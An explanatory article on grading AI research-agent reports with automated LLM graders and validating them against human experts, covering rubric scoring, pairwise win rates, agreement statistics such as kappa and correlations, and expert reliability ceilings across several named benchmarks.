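# Grading AI research reports against human analysts: what human-grounded benchmarks can establish

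## How AI research reports are graded

A research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, searches for sources, reads them and writes a long report with citations. Companies often sell these systems as "deep research". OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised "a comprehensive report at the level of a research analyst" in tens of minutes, and *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, Google Cloud's documentation for a rival product, advertises cited reports that speed up decisions. Checking these promises requires expert readers, who are slow and expensive, so most developers of tests for research agents use another AI model to grade the reports. They defend this by showing that the model's scores agree with human judgment.

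The agent runs a language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots, in a loop. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, divide the work into planning (splitting the question into smaller ones), gathering evidence, keeping notes on what has turned up, and writing. In the middle of the loop, according to Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, the agent formulates queries, reads the results, identifies gaps in its knowledge and searches again. Older retrieval systems typically fetched passages from a fixed collection and answered from those. How much agents search and read varies a good deal. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, had ten models write financial research in Chinese, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 53 searches and 50 page reads per report, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 13 searches and 5 page reads.

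Human analysts write reports to help people make decisions. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule for US brokerage firms, defines a research report as an analysis of securities with enough information to base an investment decision on, and requires a reasonable basis for any recommendation. For US intelligence agencies, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require analysis to arrive in time to act on, weigh alternative explanations, and explain how uncertain its main judgments are. Under the same standards, analysts should not avoid a difficult judgment merely to lower their risk of being wrong. A report could fail most of these requirements even if every sentence in it were true.

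There is also no single correct report to compare an AI report with, because two competent analysts can choose different evidence, stress different risks and both serve the client well. The grader therefore has no ordinary answer key, and whoever builds the test has to make a substitute.

### One grading run

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 research agents on 144 tasks in 24 subject areas. The agents saw each task's question but not its rubric, a list of criteria for that task. The rubrics averaged about 306 criteria. An automated grader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion. Software converted these verdicts into numbers, combined them into a score for each task, and averaged the task scores to get the agent's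 result. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 57%.

That makes roughly 700,000 verdicts for one results table. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from professional work tasks, human experts took over an hour on average for each comparison, so automated grading is attractive at this scale.

Huang and colleagues combine their verdicts along a tree of related topics. A weighted sum is simpler and more common. In its basic form, used in *LifeSearch* (2026), the total weight of the criteria a report passes is divided by the total weight of all the criteria. *LifeSearch* then takes an unweighted average over tasks, so a task with forty criteria counts no more than a task with ten. Some rubrics also include penalties. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses weights from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as factual errors.

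Take an invented task: should a Dutch bicycle maker open a factory in Portugal? The rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report compares production costs in the two countries | +5 | met | 5 |
| The report names the main risks to the supply of parts | +3 | not met | 0 |
| The report treats a proposed subsidy as already in force | −4 | met | −4 |

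The score is (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8, or 12.5%. The denominator includes only the positive weights because, as *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) explains, a report can at best avoid a penalty, which earns no points. Without the subsidy mistake, the same report would score 62.5%. A report that made the mistake and met neither of the other criteria would score −50%, unless the benchmark sets a floor at zero, as *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) does for summaries of clinical evidence. If the agent scores 80% on a second task, its average over the two is 46.25%.

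In the penalty row, "met" means that the fault is present. The grading instructions in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) explicitly tell the automated grader to judge whether the described behaviour is literally present, not whether the document is good.

Scoring this way also loses information. A flawless but thin report that earned one point out of eight would get 12.5% too, though a client would send it back for quite different reasons. And the cost criterion, as worded here, gives five points for any comparison of costs, including a wrong one. RubricAtlas, by Wang and colleagues, distinguishes completeness, which is whether a report contains the required analyses, right or wrong, from argument validity, which is whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. A single percentage may reflect either or both, depending only on how the criteria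 are worded.

Some benchmarks use a reference report as well as a rubric. The benchmark's developers treat this report as a standard, either drawing criteria from it or scoring the new report against it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores the new report against the reference by dividing the new report's points by the sum of both reports' points, so a score of 50% means the two reports earned equal points.

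### Scoring one report or comparing two

The bicycle example covers the grading of a single report. The other main method is pairwise comparison, in which the grader gets two reports on the same task and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes one such benchmark, DeepConsult, in which an automated grader compares each report with a baseline, commonly one by OpenAI's agent, and records a win, a loss or a tie. The two reports are shown in random order because automated graders can favour a report for its position.

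Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) grade reports in *LiveResearchBench* using checklists for coverage, error counts for consistency, and pairwise comparison for depth of analysis. They also tried a single overall rating from 0 to 10, but dropped it after it matched human judgments less than 60% of the time. The automated graders tended to judge a report favourably overall and then stop checking for errors.

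A pairwise win rate depends on the baseline and on how ties are counted. Wang and colleagues leave out ties in LiveResearchBench, so an agent that wins 30 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 50 would have a win rate of 60%, even though half of the comparisons found no clear difference. The same reports would have a lower win rate against a stronger baseline. A win also does not establish that the better report was good enough to use.

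### What people contribute

People supply at least one part of a human-grounded benchmark: the tasks, the criteria, the reference reports, the grades, or rival reports. Developers often describe any of these as human or expert involvement, but each supports a different claim.

LiveResearchBench's developers asked office workers, academics and members of the public what they would want from a research agent, and domain experts then drafted questions to match. This is evidence that the tasks resemble work people want done, but it doesn't show whether the scores are right.

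Using criteria from people supports the claim that the score reflects what knowledgeable readers care about, and the support is stronger when people did more of the work. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch. In LiveResearchBench, the model GPT-5 drafted the checklists and experts vetted them, which catches bad items more readily than missing ones. EvidenceAgentBench uses rubrics written by its author, which physicians are still reviewing and marking *keep*, *edit*, *delete* or *unsure*.

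Professionals' reports are evidence of what professionals do. Wang and colleagues built RubricAtlas from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports by 64 institutions, identifying the analytical questions that recur across reports of the same type. A high score therefore means that an agent covered what analysts usually cover, which may not be what matters most to a client. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures recurrence, not importance. By contrast, Google's research agent produced the reference reports in DeepResearch Bench, so that component of the benchmark has no human grounding.

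Human grades are the only one of the five that can show that an automated grader judges as people do. DRBench Pro is a clear example because a model generated both the questions and the criteria from Wikipedia articles, and people only labeled the verdicts. Their labels agreed closely with the automated grader's, which is good evidence that the grader applies the criteria as a person would. This agreement provides no evidence that a person would have chosen those criteria.

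Finally, people can write their own reports on the same tasks, to be compared with the AI's. In GDPval, experts ranked pieces of work without knowing whether a model or a professional had produced them. Claims that AI reports are as good as an analyst's need a comparison like this. An agent that scores 90% on a rubric may be far better or far worse than a human analyst, and nobody can tell until an analyst has done the same task.

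### Measuring agreement

A validation study, often called a meta-evaluation in papers, has both people and an automated grader judge the same set of reports, then compares the results. *LitReview Arena* (2026), for instance, had a language model judge 500 pairs of literature reviews that experts had already voted on. It then measured how often the model agreed with the experts on a pair and how closely the model's ranking of the competing systems matched theirs.

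Agreement can be measured at three levels: single rubric items (criterion-level), individual reports (report-level), and the average scores or ranking of agents (system-level). A grader can make many mistakes on single items and still rank the agents well, provided the mistakes don't favor any agent and largely cancel out in the averages.

The simplest statistic for single verdicts is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which the grader and the human give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a human expert marks 90 of 100 criteria as met and 10 as not met. An automated grader that makes five mistakes in each direction agrees with the expert on 90% of the criteria, but so does one that answers "met" every time without reading the report.

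| Automated grader | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mistakes in each direction | 90% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Always answers "met" | 90% | 0.00 | 0.47 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the grader that made mistakes in both directions, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, an automated grader and human experts agreed on 96.2% of verdicts where chance would give 57.6%, for a kappa of 0.91. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement when one verdict is rare. Two automated grading set-ups in RubricAtlas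 agreed 99.0% of the time on whether a report had triggered a penalty, but kappa was only 0.39 because nearly all the agreement was on penalties that neither had flagged.

Macro-F1 deals with the same problem differently. It computes an F1 score for each possible verdict and averages the scores with equal weight, so that, as *LiveMedBench* (2026) argues, the more common verdict cannot dominate the result. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. For the verdict "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the human shares, and recall is the share of the human's "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives. The agreement in DRBench Pro was a macro-F1 of 0.893. A score of 0.7 does not mean the same thing in kappa and macro-F1 because they are on different scales. The grader that never reads gets a kappa of zero but a macro-F1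 of 0.47.

Researchers compare scores and rankings using correlations, which range from −1 to 1. Suppose experts give four agents average scores of 80, 70, 60 and 50, and an automated grader gives the same agents 55, 57, 50 and 45. Pearson correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, and is 0.89 here. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, and is 0.80 because the grader swapped the top two agents. Kendall's tau takes the number of pairs of agents that the experts and the grader put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, which gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The three measures differ on the same data, and a paper that reports Pearson will tend to show closer agreement than one that reports tau.

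None of the three shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall. In the example, the grader's marks are 5 to 25 points below the experts'. Real graders also differ in this way. One of the two in RubricAtlas scored reports 8 points lower on average than the other, yet their rankings of ten agents had a tau of 0.87, meaning they disagreed on the order of three pairs out of 45. That might be good enough for a buyer choosing between agents. But if a firm wanted to accept any report scoring above 50, the choice of grader would decide many cases.

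The abstract of *DeepResearch Bench* describes its automated scores as "highly aligned with expert judges", and developers of other benchmarks make similar claims. The meaning of such a claim depends on which statistic was used, whether it was calculated across agents or individual reports, which reports were included, and whose judgments served as the standard. Even if a benchmark ranks agents well, its ranking does not establish whether a single report is sound, which is what someone about to act on that report needs to know.

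## Agreement between automated scores and expert judgments

A claim that a grader agrees with experts means little unless the reader knows how many verdicts were averaged before the comparison. A ranking of research agents averages hundreds or thousands of verdicts, while criterion-level agreement compares individual verdicts.

*DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of business research tasks that is separate from DRBench Pro, compared its automated grader with human judgments on individual criteria. Four people judged whether each of 264 insights in AI reports appeared in a list of expected insights. They agreed with the automated grader 91.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.683. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 73% agreement.

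Report-level agreement can be measured on scores or on choices between two reports on the same task. For scores, researchers either pool the reports from all tasks and compute one correlation, or compute a correlation within each task and average the results. The two methods can give quite different answers. Pooling tends to give a higher figure if some agents are much better than others or some tasks are much harder, because detecting these broad differences raises the correlation. A client with several reports on one question needs the within-task figure.

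In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured criterion-level, report-level and system-level agreement on one set of reports. Thirty configurations, each pairing one of five agent frameworks with one of six language models, wrote weekly investment reports on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia. Grok 4.7 graded each report against a rubric of about 42 yes-or-no items. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from another company, then rescored every report from each configuration's first run.

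| Level | What the two graders scored | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 58,374 rubric items | Cohen's kappa | 0.73 |
| Report | 1,391 reports, pooled | Pearson correlation | 0.81 |
| System | 30 configurations | Spearman correlation | 0.96 |

The three statistics are on different scales, so the size of each step doesn't mean much, but the direction is typical.

Both graders in this comparison are language models. A language model also wrote the rubrics from reference reports by other AI agents, and no person validated the rubrics. The table is good evidence that another language model would produce much the same ranking from the same rubrics, but it doesn't show that a financial analyst would. Two language models can make the same mistakes, and Peng and colleagues warn that both of theirs may reward fluent writing and miss subtle errors of reasoning.

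### Why averaging raises agreement

Suppose the true quality of the agents in a study varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. An expert's score for any single report differs from the agent's true quality by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points, because the report was unusually good or the expert was in a bad mood. The automated grader's scores have random errors of the same size, unrelated to the expert's. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then the variance they share divided by the total variance:

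Single reports: 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20

Averages over 50 tasks: 25 / (25 + 100/50) = 0.93

Averaging over 50 tasks divides the variance of the random errors by 50 and does not change the real differences between agents. The grader's scores for individual reports still have a correlation of only 0.20 with the expert's. Averaging also reduces random error within a report, when the report's score combines dozens of rubric items.

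Errors cancel out this way only if they don't depend on which agent wrote the report. Suppose the grader also has a fixed bias for or against each agent's style, with a standard deviation of 5 points across agents. This bias shifts all of an agent's scores by the same amount, so averaging over tasks can't remove it. The correlation over 50 tasks drops to 25 / √(27 × 52) = 0.67, and even with unlimited tasks it would not rise above 0.71. A high system-level correlation is therefore some evidence against large biases of this kind.

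Agreement between system rankings is weak evidence when few systems are compared. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five automated graders with human votes on about 4,000 pairwise comparisons among nine AI systems. The median kappa for single verdicts was only 0.217. The study then simulated graders that made mistakes just as often but at random, and every real grader's ranking fell within the range that the simulation produced. A ranking of nine systems therefore could not reveal whether the real graders' mistakes were random.

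### DeepResearch Bench and its human study

DeepResearch Bench compares a careful grading method and a crude one against the same expert scores, which makes it a good test of how much the level matters. The benchmark has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues sorted 96,147 queries from users of search-enabled chatbots by subject, then had experts write new tasks across 22 fields in matching proportions.

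Their method for grading reports is RACE, short for Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation. It has four fixed dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, following the instructions, and readability. For each task, a language model decides how much weight each dimension should have, then writes specific criteria within each dimension and gives those weights too. The dimension weights add up to 1, as do the criterion weights within each dimension. The grader reads the new report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion. A report's points are

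S = Σ W(d) × w(d, k) × s(d, k)

where W(d) is the weight of dimension d, w(d, k) is the weight of criterion k within it, s(d, k) is the report's score on that criterion, and the sum runs over all the criteria in all four dimensions. The final score is then the new report's share of the two reports' combined points.

In an invented example, the weights are 0.3 for comprehensiveness, 0.4 for depth, 0.2 for instructions and 0.1 for readability. The new report averages 8, 6, 9 and 8 on these dimensions, which gives it 7.4 points. The reference averages 8, 8, 9 and 9, which gives it 8.3. The new report's final score is 7.4 / (7.4 + 8.3), or 47.1%.

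This formula makes the differences between scores smaller. A report with 10% fewer points than the reference scores 47.4%, and one with half the points scores 33.3%. OpenAI's agent averaged 46.5% and Perplexity's 40.5%, which correspond to roughly 13% and 32% fewer points than the reference.

Google's agent produced the reference reports in April 2025, when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that served as the grader. The agent scored 49.7% on the benchmark, about what one would expect from comparing its reports with others it produced. RACE therefore measures how a report compares with the spring 2025 version of Google's agent, as scored by a Google model. That may still be a useful measure, but only the human study can show whether it matches expert opinion.

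For that study, Du's team used 200 reports, one from each of four research agents on each of the 50 Chinese tasks. Three experts scored every report on each task. The work took 225 hours, or about 22 minutes per reading. The team itself estimates that a thorough review typically takes 30 to 60 minutes, so the expert scores are probably fairly noisy.

The developers then compared these scores with those from several versions of the automated grader. The plain prompt in the table is just an instruction to score the report.

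| Grading method | Expert preferences matched | System-level correlation | Average correlation within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.9% | 0.989 | 0.40 |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% | 0.975 | 0.58 |
| RACE without any weights | 71.1% | 0.997 | 0.59 |
| Full RACE | 71.3% | 0.995 | 0.60 |

The percentages show how often the grader and the experts preferred the same one of two reports on the same task. Guessing would get about 50%, so the plain prompt is only a little better than chance, and RACE is clearly better than the plain prompt. The elaborate weights add almost nothing, but the reference report accounts for a good part of the gain, even though no person wrote it. It may help by giving the grader something definite to compare with.

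None of this is visible in the system-level correlations. The plain prompt's correlation of 0.989 is nearly the same as RACE's 0.995. It is also higher than the figure for RACE without the reference report, even though that version matched the experts' preferences far more often than the plain prompt did. A developer who had only the system-level column could reasonably conclude that the plain prompt was fine. Du and colleagues kept the same agreement figures in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, although some of the agents' scores changed.

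RACE also matched the experts slightly more often than the experts matched one another, which they did 68.4% of the time. By the paper's definition, the human preference for each of the 300 pairs of reports comes from the average of three experts' scores. An average is steadier than any one person's opinion, so a grader could beat the human figure just because its target is easier to match. But the published percentages can't come from 300 comparisons, because 58.89% of 300 is not a whole number. They all fit 900, which suggests three comparisons per pair. The comparison with the human figure is fair if RACE was compared with each of the three experts separately, but not if three runs of RACE were compared with the average.

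### Four systems are too few

Each system-level correlation in DeepResearch Bench rests on four points, one per agent. Four agents can be ranked in 24 orders, so a grader that ranked them at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24. It would reach a Spearman correlation of at least 0.80 one time in six, since an order with just one pair of neighbours swapped still scores 0.80. With nine agents there are 362,880 possible orders, so a high correlation is much less likely to arise by chance.

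Pearson correlation uses the scores as well as their order, but here it is still calculated from only four points. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.79 to 1.00 for RACE's correlation of 0.995 and 0.56 to 1.00 for the plain prompt's 0.989. The approximation is crude for so small a sample, and it treats the four agents as a random draw from a larger population. Even so, the intervals overlap so much that the difference between the two correlations is not evidence that RACE agrees better with the experts.

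Du and colleagues, who developed the benchmark, have since shown that the figures can change markedly with the choice of grader. They tested three newer models as graders on the same 200 reports because Google had announced that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026.

| Grader using RACE | Expert preferences matched | System-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 71.3% | 0.995 |
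| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 0.897 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 0.901 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.0% | 0.868 |

GPT-5.5 was the best of the four at choosing between reports, but its system-level correlation fell by a tenth, to 0.897. At face value, the system-level figures would put the plain prompt from 2025 ahead of all three new models using the full method. GPT-5.5 may be biased for or against one of the agents, which would matter for a leaderboard, or the drop may be noise. The interval around its correlation runs from about −0.46 to 1.00, which is too wide to distinguish these explanations. The developers still adopted GPT-5.5 because of its overall score, which averages four measures of agreement. This seems reasonable, though the averaging gives a correlation over four agents as much weight as a rate based on hundreds of comparisons.

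Researchers who evaluate machine translation faced this problem well before research agents existed. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024), a study of automatic scores for machine-written text, cites earlier work which found that system-level correlation barely distinguishes one translation metric from another. Human scores add further uncertainty. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that a correlation may be high because human and automatic averages happened to agree in one round of data collection, and that repeating the experiment could give a different result.

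### Close contests and easy ones

A correlation also depends on which systems the researchers include. Suppose experts and an automated grader score three good agents and one very poor one:

| Agent | Experts | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 |
| B | 72 | 70 |
| C | 74 | 72 |
| D | 30 | 30 |

Among A, B and C, the grader does worse than chance. It ranks the experts' last choice first, and the Pearson correlation is −0.50. Adding D raises the correlation to 0.99, but this shows only that the grader can recognise a bad agent. Kendall's tau is less affected by D because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and it rises from −0.33 to only 0.33.

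*Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found this effect in real machine translation data. When a few systems are much worse or much better than the rest, most metrics score those systems correctly, and the Pearson correlation overstates how reliable the metrics are for the others. In one comparison, removing two outlying systems greatly widened the gap between the metrics. *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (2024) examined groups of four or eight systems adjacent in the human ranking. For the most widely used metrics, the correlation varied greatly from group to group. Adding the original, uncorrected text as if it were another system raised most metrics' correlations so much that the metrics became hard to compare.

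People mostly need benchmarks to compare systems of similar quality, such as a new version and the old one, or two leading agents they might buy. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that in standard validation, summarization metrics get credit for ranking "easy" pairs of systems, which differ widely in quality. It proposes measuring agreement with human judgments on more realistic pairs, where the systems are close in quality.

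Herculean ranks some configurations that are far apart in quality and others that are nearly tied. Its 30 configurations averaged between about 4 and 8.8 out of 10 for report quality, and a correlation of 0.96 between the two graders is plausible over that whole range. But the ten configurations that used Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4 all scored between 8.2 and 8.6, and the graders could disagree completely about the order of those ten without lowering the overall correlation much. The second grader was also 0.6 points more lenient on average, which is more than the spread among the ten.

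### Ties and dropped tasks

Experts often can't say which of two reports is better, and how a study counts these ties can change the agreement rate by many percentage points. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of reports and call 20 of them ties. An automated grader that scores to two decimal places will almost never produce a tie. If it picks the experts' choice in 60 of the other 80 pairs, its agreement rate is 75% when the ties are excluded and about 60% when they are included.

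| How the study treats the experts' ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| As mistakes by the grader | 60% |
| As half right | 70% |
| Leaves them out | 75% |

All three ways of handling ties are defensible. Leaving ties out makes sense if a tie means that either choice would do, while counting them as mistakes makes sense if the grader ought to recognise that two reports are equally good. But readers can be misled when they compare percentages from studies with different rules. The DeepResearch Bench paper counts a tie as a match only if both sides call it a tie. *Ideation Arena* (2026), in which researchers compared AI-generated research ideas, counts a tie as half a vote for each idea and finds that the experts agree with one another on overall quality 56.8% of the time. Because the rules differ, the gap between this figure and the 68.4% in DeepResearch Bench doesn't show that ideas are harder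 to judge than reports.

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reports that draw on images as well as text, adopted the same pairwise and system-level measures. Only summary results survive from its original human study, and its developers acknowledge that they can no longer reconstruct the individual votes, the number of pairs or the rule for handling ties.

Dropping tasks has a similar effect. The correlation of 0.60 within a task in DeepResearch Bench covers only 37 of the 50 tasks. The developers first calculated an intraclass correlation for each task, which measures how consistently the three experts scored its four reports:

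(MSB − MSW) / (MSB + 2 × MSW)

MSB measures how much the reports' average scores differ from one another, and MSW measures how much the experts' scores differ for the same report. The result is negative when MSW is larger than MSB. The developers removed the 13 tasks where this happened.

There is a good reason to exclude tasks on which the experts disagreed. If three experts can't agree on which of four reports is better, there is no clear human judgment for the grader to match, and a low correlation would not mean that it grades badly. But the 0.60 then describes only the clearer cases. If the grader's correlation on the 13 excluded tasks averaged zero, the figure for all 50 would be 0.45. Someone using the grader on a new question can't know in advance whether experts would agree about it, so the lower figure might be closer to the correlation they would get.

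Removing tasks on which experts disagree can also change the mix of subjects. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Their kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation, 0.371 on daily life and 0.348 on the arts. Filtering such a collection by agreement would leave relatively more law and less art, so the grader's agreement with experts on the remaining tasks would reveal less about how well it handles matters of taste.

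### Ranking products, choosing a report, accepting a report

System-level agreement supports using a benchmark to rank products. The support is strong if the study covers many agents, including some of similar quality, and has enough expert scores to make the human ranking stable. Herculean covers many agents but uses no experts. DeepResearch Bench has expert scores for only four agents. A buyer could reasonably use either benchmark to rule out a very weak agent, but a one-point lead on either is little reason to prefer one agent to another.

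Even a well-supported ranking may be unsuitable for choosing the better of two reports on the same question. The relevant evidence for that decision is pairwise agreement or correlation within tasks, and the two measures give similar results. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of r means that the grader and the experts put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.60, this is 70%, close to the 71.3% that RACE achieved. A firm that let RACE choose would go against the experts' preference nearly three times in ten. That could be acceptable for deciding which draft to read first, especially since many of the disagreements probably involve reports of similar quality, but RACE's choice is a weak basis for discarding the other draft.

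Accepting a single report based on its score is harder still, and none of these figures justifies it. A grader could rank every pair perfectly and still give high marks to a set of reports that are all unfit for use. To accept reports above some cut-off, a firm would need to know how often experts reject the reports that pass and how often they would have accepted the ones that fail. Correlations don't give these rates. *Dear Algo* (2026), which uses an automated grader to check search results, also notes that agreement and system-level correlation do not calibrate a numeric score or justify a new cut-off. By that reasoning, a validation study applies to the whole set-up, including the model version, prompt, rubric, scale and threshold.

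RACE has the added difficulty that its scores are relative, so a report that scores 50% is fit to use only if the reference report was.

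## Experts as the standard: how far they agree and which experts count

If two experts often disagree about the same reports, no grader can match both, and low agreement may reflect the experts' disagreement as much as the grader's faults. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, examined this problem for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions from real users.

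The benchmark's automated grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them. Answer recall is the share of required points the report covers, and answer relevance is the share of its paragraphs that address the question. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

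Hwang and colleagues hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In the first of three settings, each expert received randomly chosen questions, read reports from three of six systems, and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each question took 45 to 50 minutes. Each ranking of three reports contains three pairs, so 200 questions produced 600 pairwise judgments, and each pair was judged by two experts.

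The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, and the grader agreed with the experts on 51.6%. With three possible verdicts, random guessing would have agreed a third of the time.

Many of the experts' disagreements were mild. The 55.0% agreement figure counts it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. The paper reports that giving half credit in these cases raises agreement to 82.9%, but half credit could raise it to 77.5% at most, even if every disagreement involved a tie. Full credit would fit the reported figure, and would mean that the experts picked opposite winners on about 17% of pairs and that only one of them saw a difference on another 28%.

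| | All pairs | Pairs where both experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's agreement with experts | 51.6% | 62.4% |
| Report-level correlation | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| System-level correlation | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| System-level correlation without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The correlations are Kendall's tau-b, which allows for ties. The report-level correlation is weak even for pairs on which the experts agreed. One system, the research assistant Elicit, accounts for much of the disagreement about rankings. The grader ranked it second of six, while the experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues had converted all reports to one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read. That is a plausible reason to leave Elicit out, but they did so after seeing the results, so the correlation of 1.00 without it probably overstates the agreement.

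The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of grader. Hwang and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer and larger models, and agreement with the experts stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. The models' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92.

### Overall preferences and separate qualities

In the other two settings, the experts also rated each report on the four qualities that the grader scores. The grader's score for answer recall, for example, can therefore be compared with an expert's rating of answer recall as well as with the expert's overall preference. The table gives the results for the second setting, which had 60 pairs.

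| Grader's score | Agreement with overall preference | Agreement with the expert's rating of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | 25.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| Average of the four | 65.0% | 66.7% |

The second column suggests that the grader measures answer recall moderately well, and that the experts' preferences depended mostly on other things. The first column alone would suggest that the grader can't measure recall at all. A developer who wants to know whether a particular score works therefore has to ask experts about the quality that score is meant to measure.

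Even then, the experts and the grader may be checking different parts of the report. The experts chose which claims to check, and often chose ones the grader hadn't checked. In a follow-up study, Hwang and colleagues gave 15 researchers 80 claims that the grader had already judged. Agreement was 69% on whether a claim had full support and 75% on whether a citation supported its claim.

### How expert the experts are

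The second and third settings differ in how well the experts knew the questions. In the second, four experts picked existing questions within or near their own field. In the third, all five wrote new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and then judged the reports that answered them. The grader's overall score agreed with the experts' preferences 65.0% of the time in the second setting and 57.3% in the third, and the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.25.

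Hwang and colleagues conclude that the grader can estimate how a general researcher would judge a report, but not how a deep expert would. The evidence for this is thin. The percentages come from 60 and 75 pairs, and the difference of 7.7 points has a 95% interval from roughly −9 to +24, even treating pairs from the same question as independent. The questions and one of the systems also changed between settings. The system changed because the team couldn't get access to Elicit for the third setting, which probably strengthens their conclusion, since removing Elicit had raised agreement in the first. On answer relevance, however, the grader agreed with the question writers more often (54.7%) than with the near-experts (43.3%).

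A second follow-up offers some evidence that depth matters. Experts reviewed 151 cases in which the grader had disagreed with them about a passage's relevance, often with the grader's reasons in front of them. They could keep their verdict, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective. In both settings they kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts were more likely to switch, while question writers more often called the difference subjective. Some of the switching may be due to persuasive explanations rather than better verdicts, particularly among people who knew the topic less well.

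Most validation studies don't allow this comparison. Hwang and colleagues list eleven other benchmarks that compare automated scores with human judgments, and all of them assigned questions to their experts at random. An economist who grades a randomly assigned report on banking rules has some relevant expertise, but may not know which omissions matter. Clients who commission reports, like the question writers, know why they asked.

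### The expert ceiling

On pairwise verdicts, a grader can agree with individual experts more often than the experts agree with one another, though developers often treat the experts' agreement as the upper limit. In Hwang and colleagues' first setting, a grader could have matched both experts on the 55% of pairs where they agreed and one expert on the remaining 45%. Its agreement with individual experts would then have been 55% + 45%/2 = 77.5%. The actual grader's agreement was 51.6%, which is close to the experts' 55% but well below this limit.

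For scores, there is a standard derivation of the expert ceiling, the highest correlation with expert ratings that any grader could reach. Suppose an expert's score for a report is the report's true quality plus a random error, and the errors of different experts are unrelated. Let T be the variance of true quality across reports and E the variance of one expert's errors. The reliability of a single expert, which is also the correlation between two experts' scores, is

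R₁ = T / (T + E)

Averaging the scores of k experts divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the panel's average is therefore T / (T + E/k), which can be rewritten as

R_k = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which *SCRIBE* (2026) uses to predict how reliable a larger or smaller panel would be. Now imagine a perfect grader whose scores equal the true quality of every report. The covariance between its scores and the panel's average is T, because the experts' errors are unrelated to quality. Its correlation with the panel is

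T / √(T × (T + E/k)) = √R_k

With R₁ = 0.559 and three experts, R₃ = 1.677 / 2.118 = 0.79, and the ceiling is √0.79 = 0.89. A perfect grader would score 0.89 rather than 1 because the experts' own ratings contain error.

The ceiling is also higher than a typical human's score, because individual experts make errors too. If one more expert of the same quality were compared with the panel, the correlation would be √(R₁ × R₃), or 0.67. A grader that scores 0.67 is therefore about as good as one expert, and a grader that scores 0.80 is better than one expert but still imperfect. The gap between the ceiling and a single human can be much larger. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), a study of spoken fluency in a second language, the ceiling for correlation with the average of 80 raters was 0.99, but a single rater's correlation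 with that average was only 0.62.

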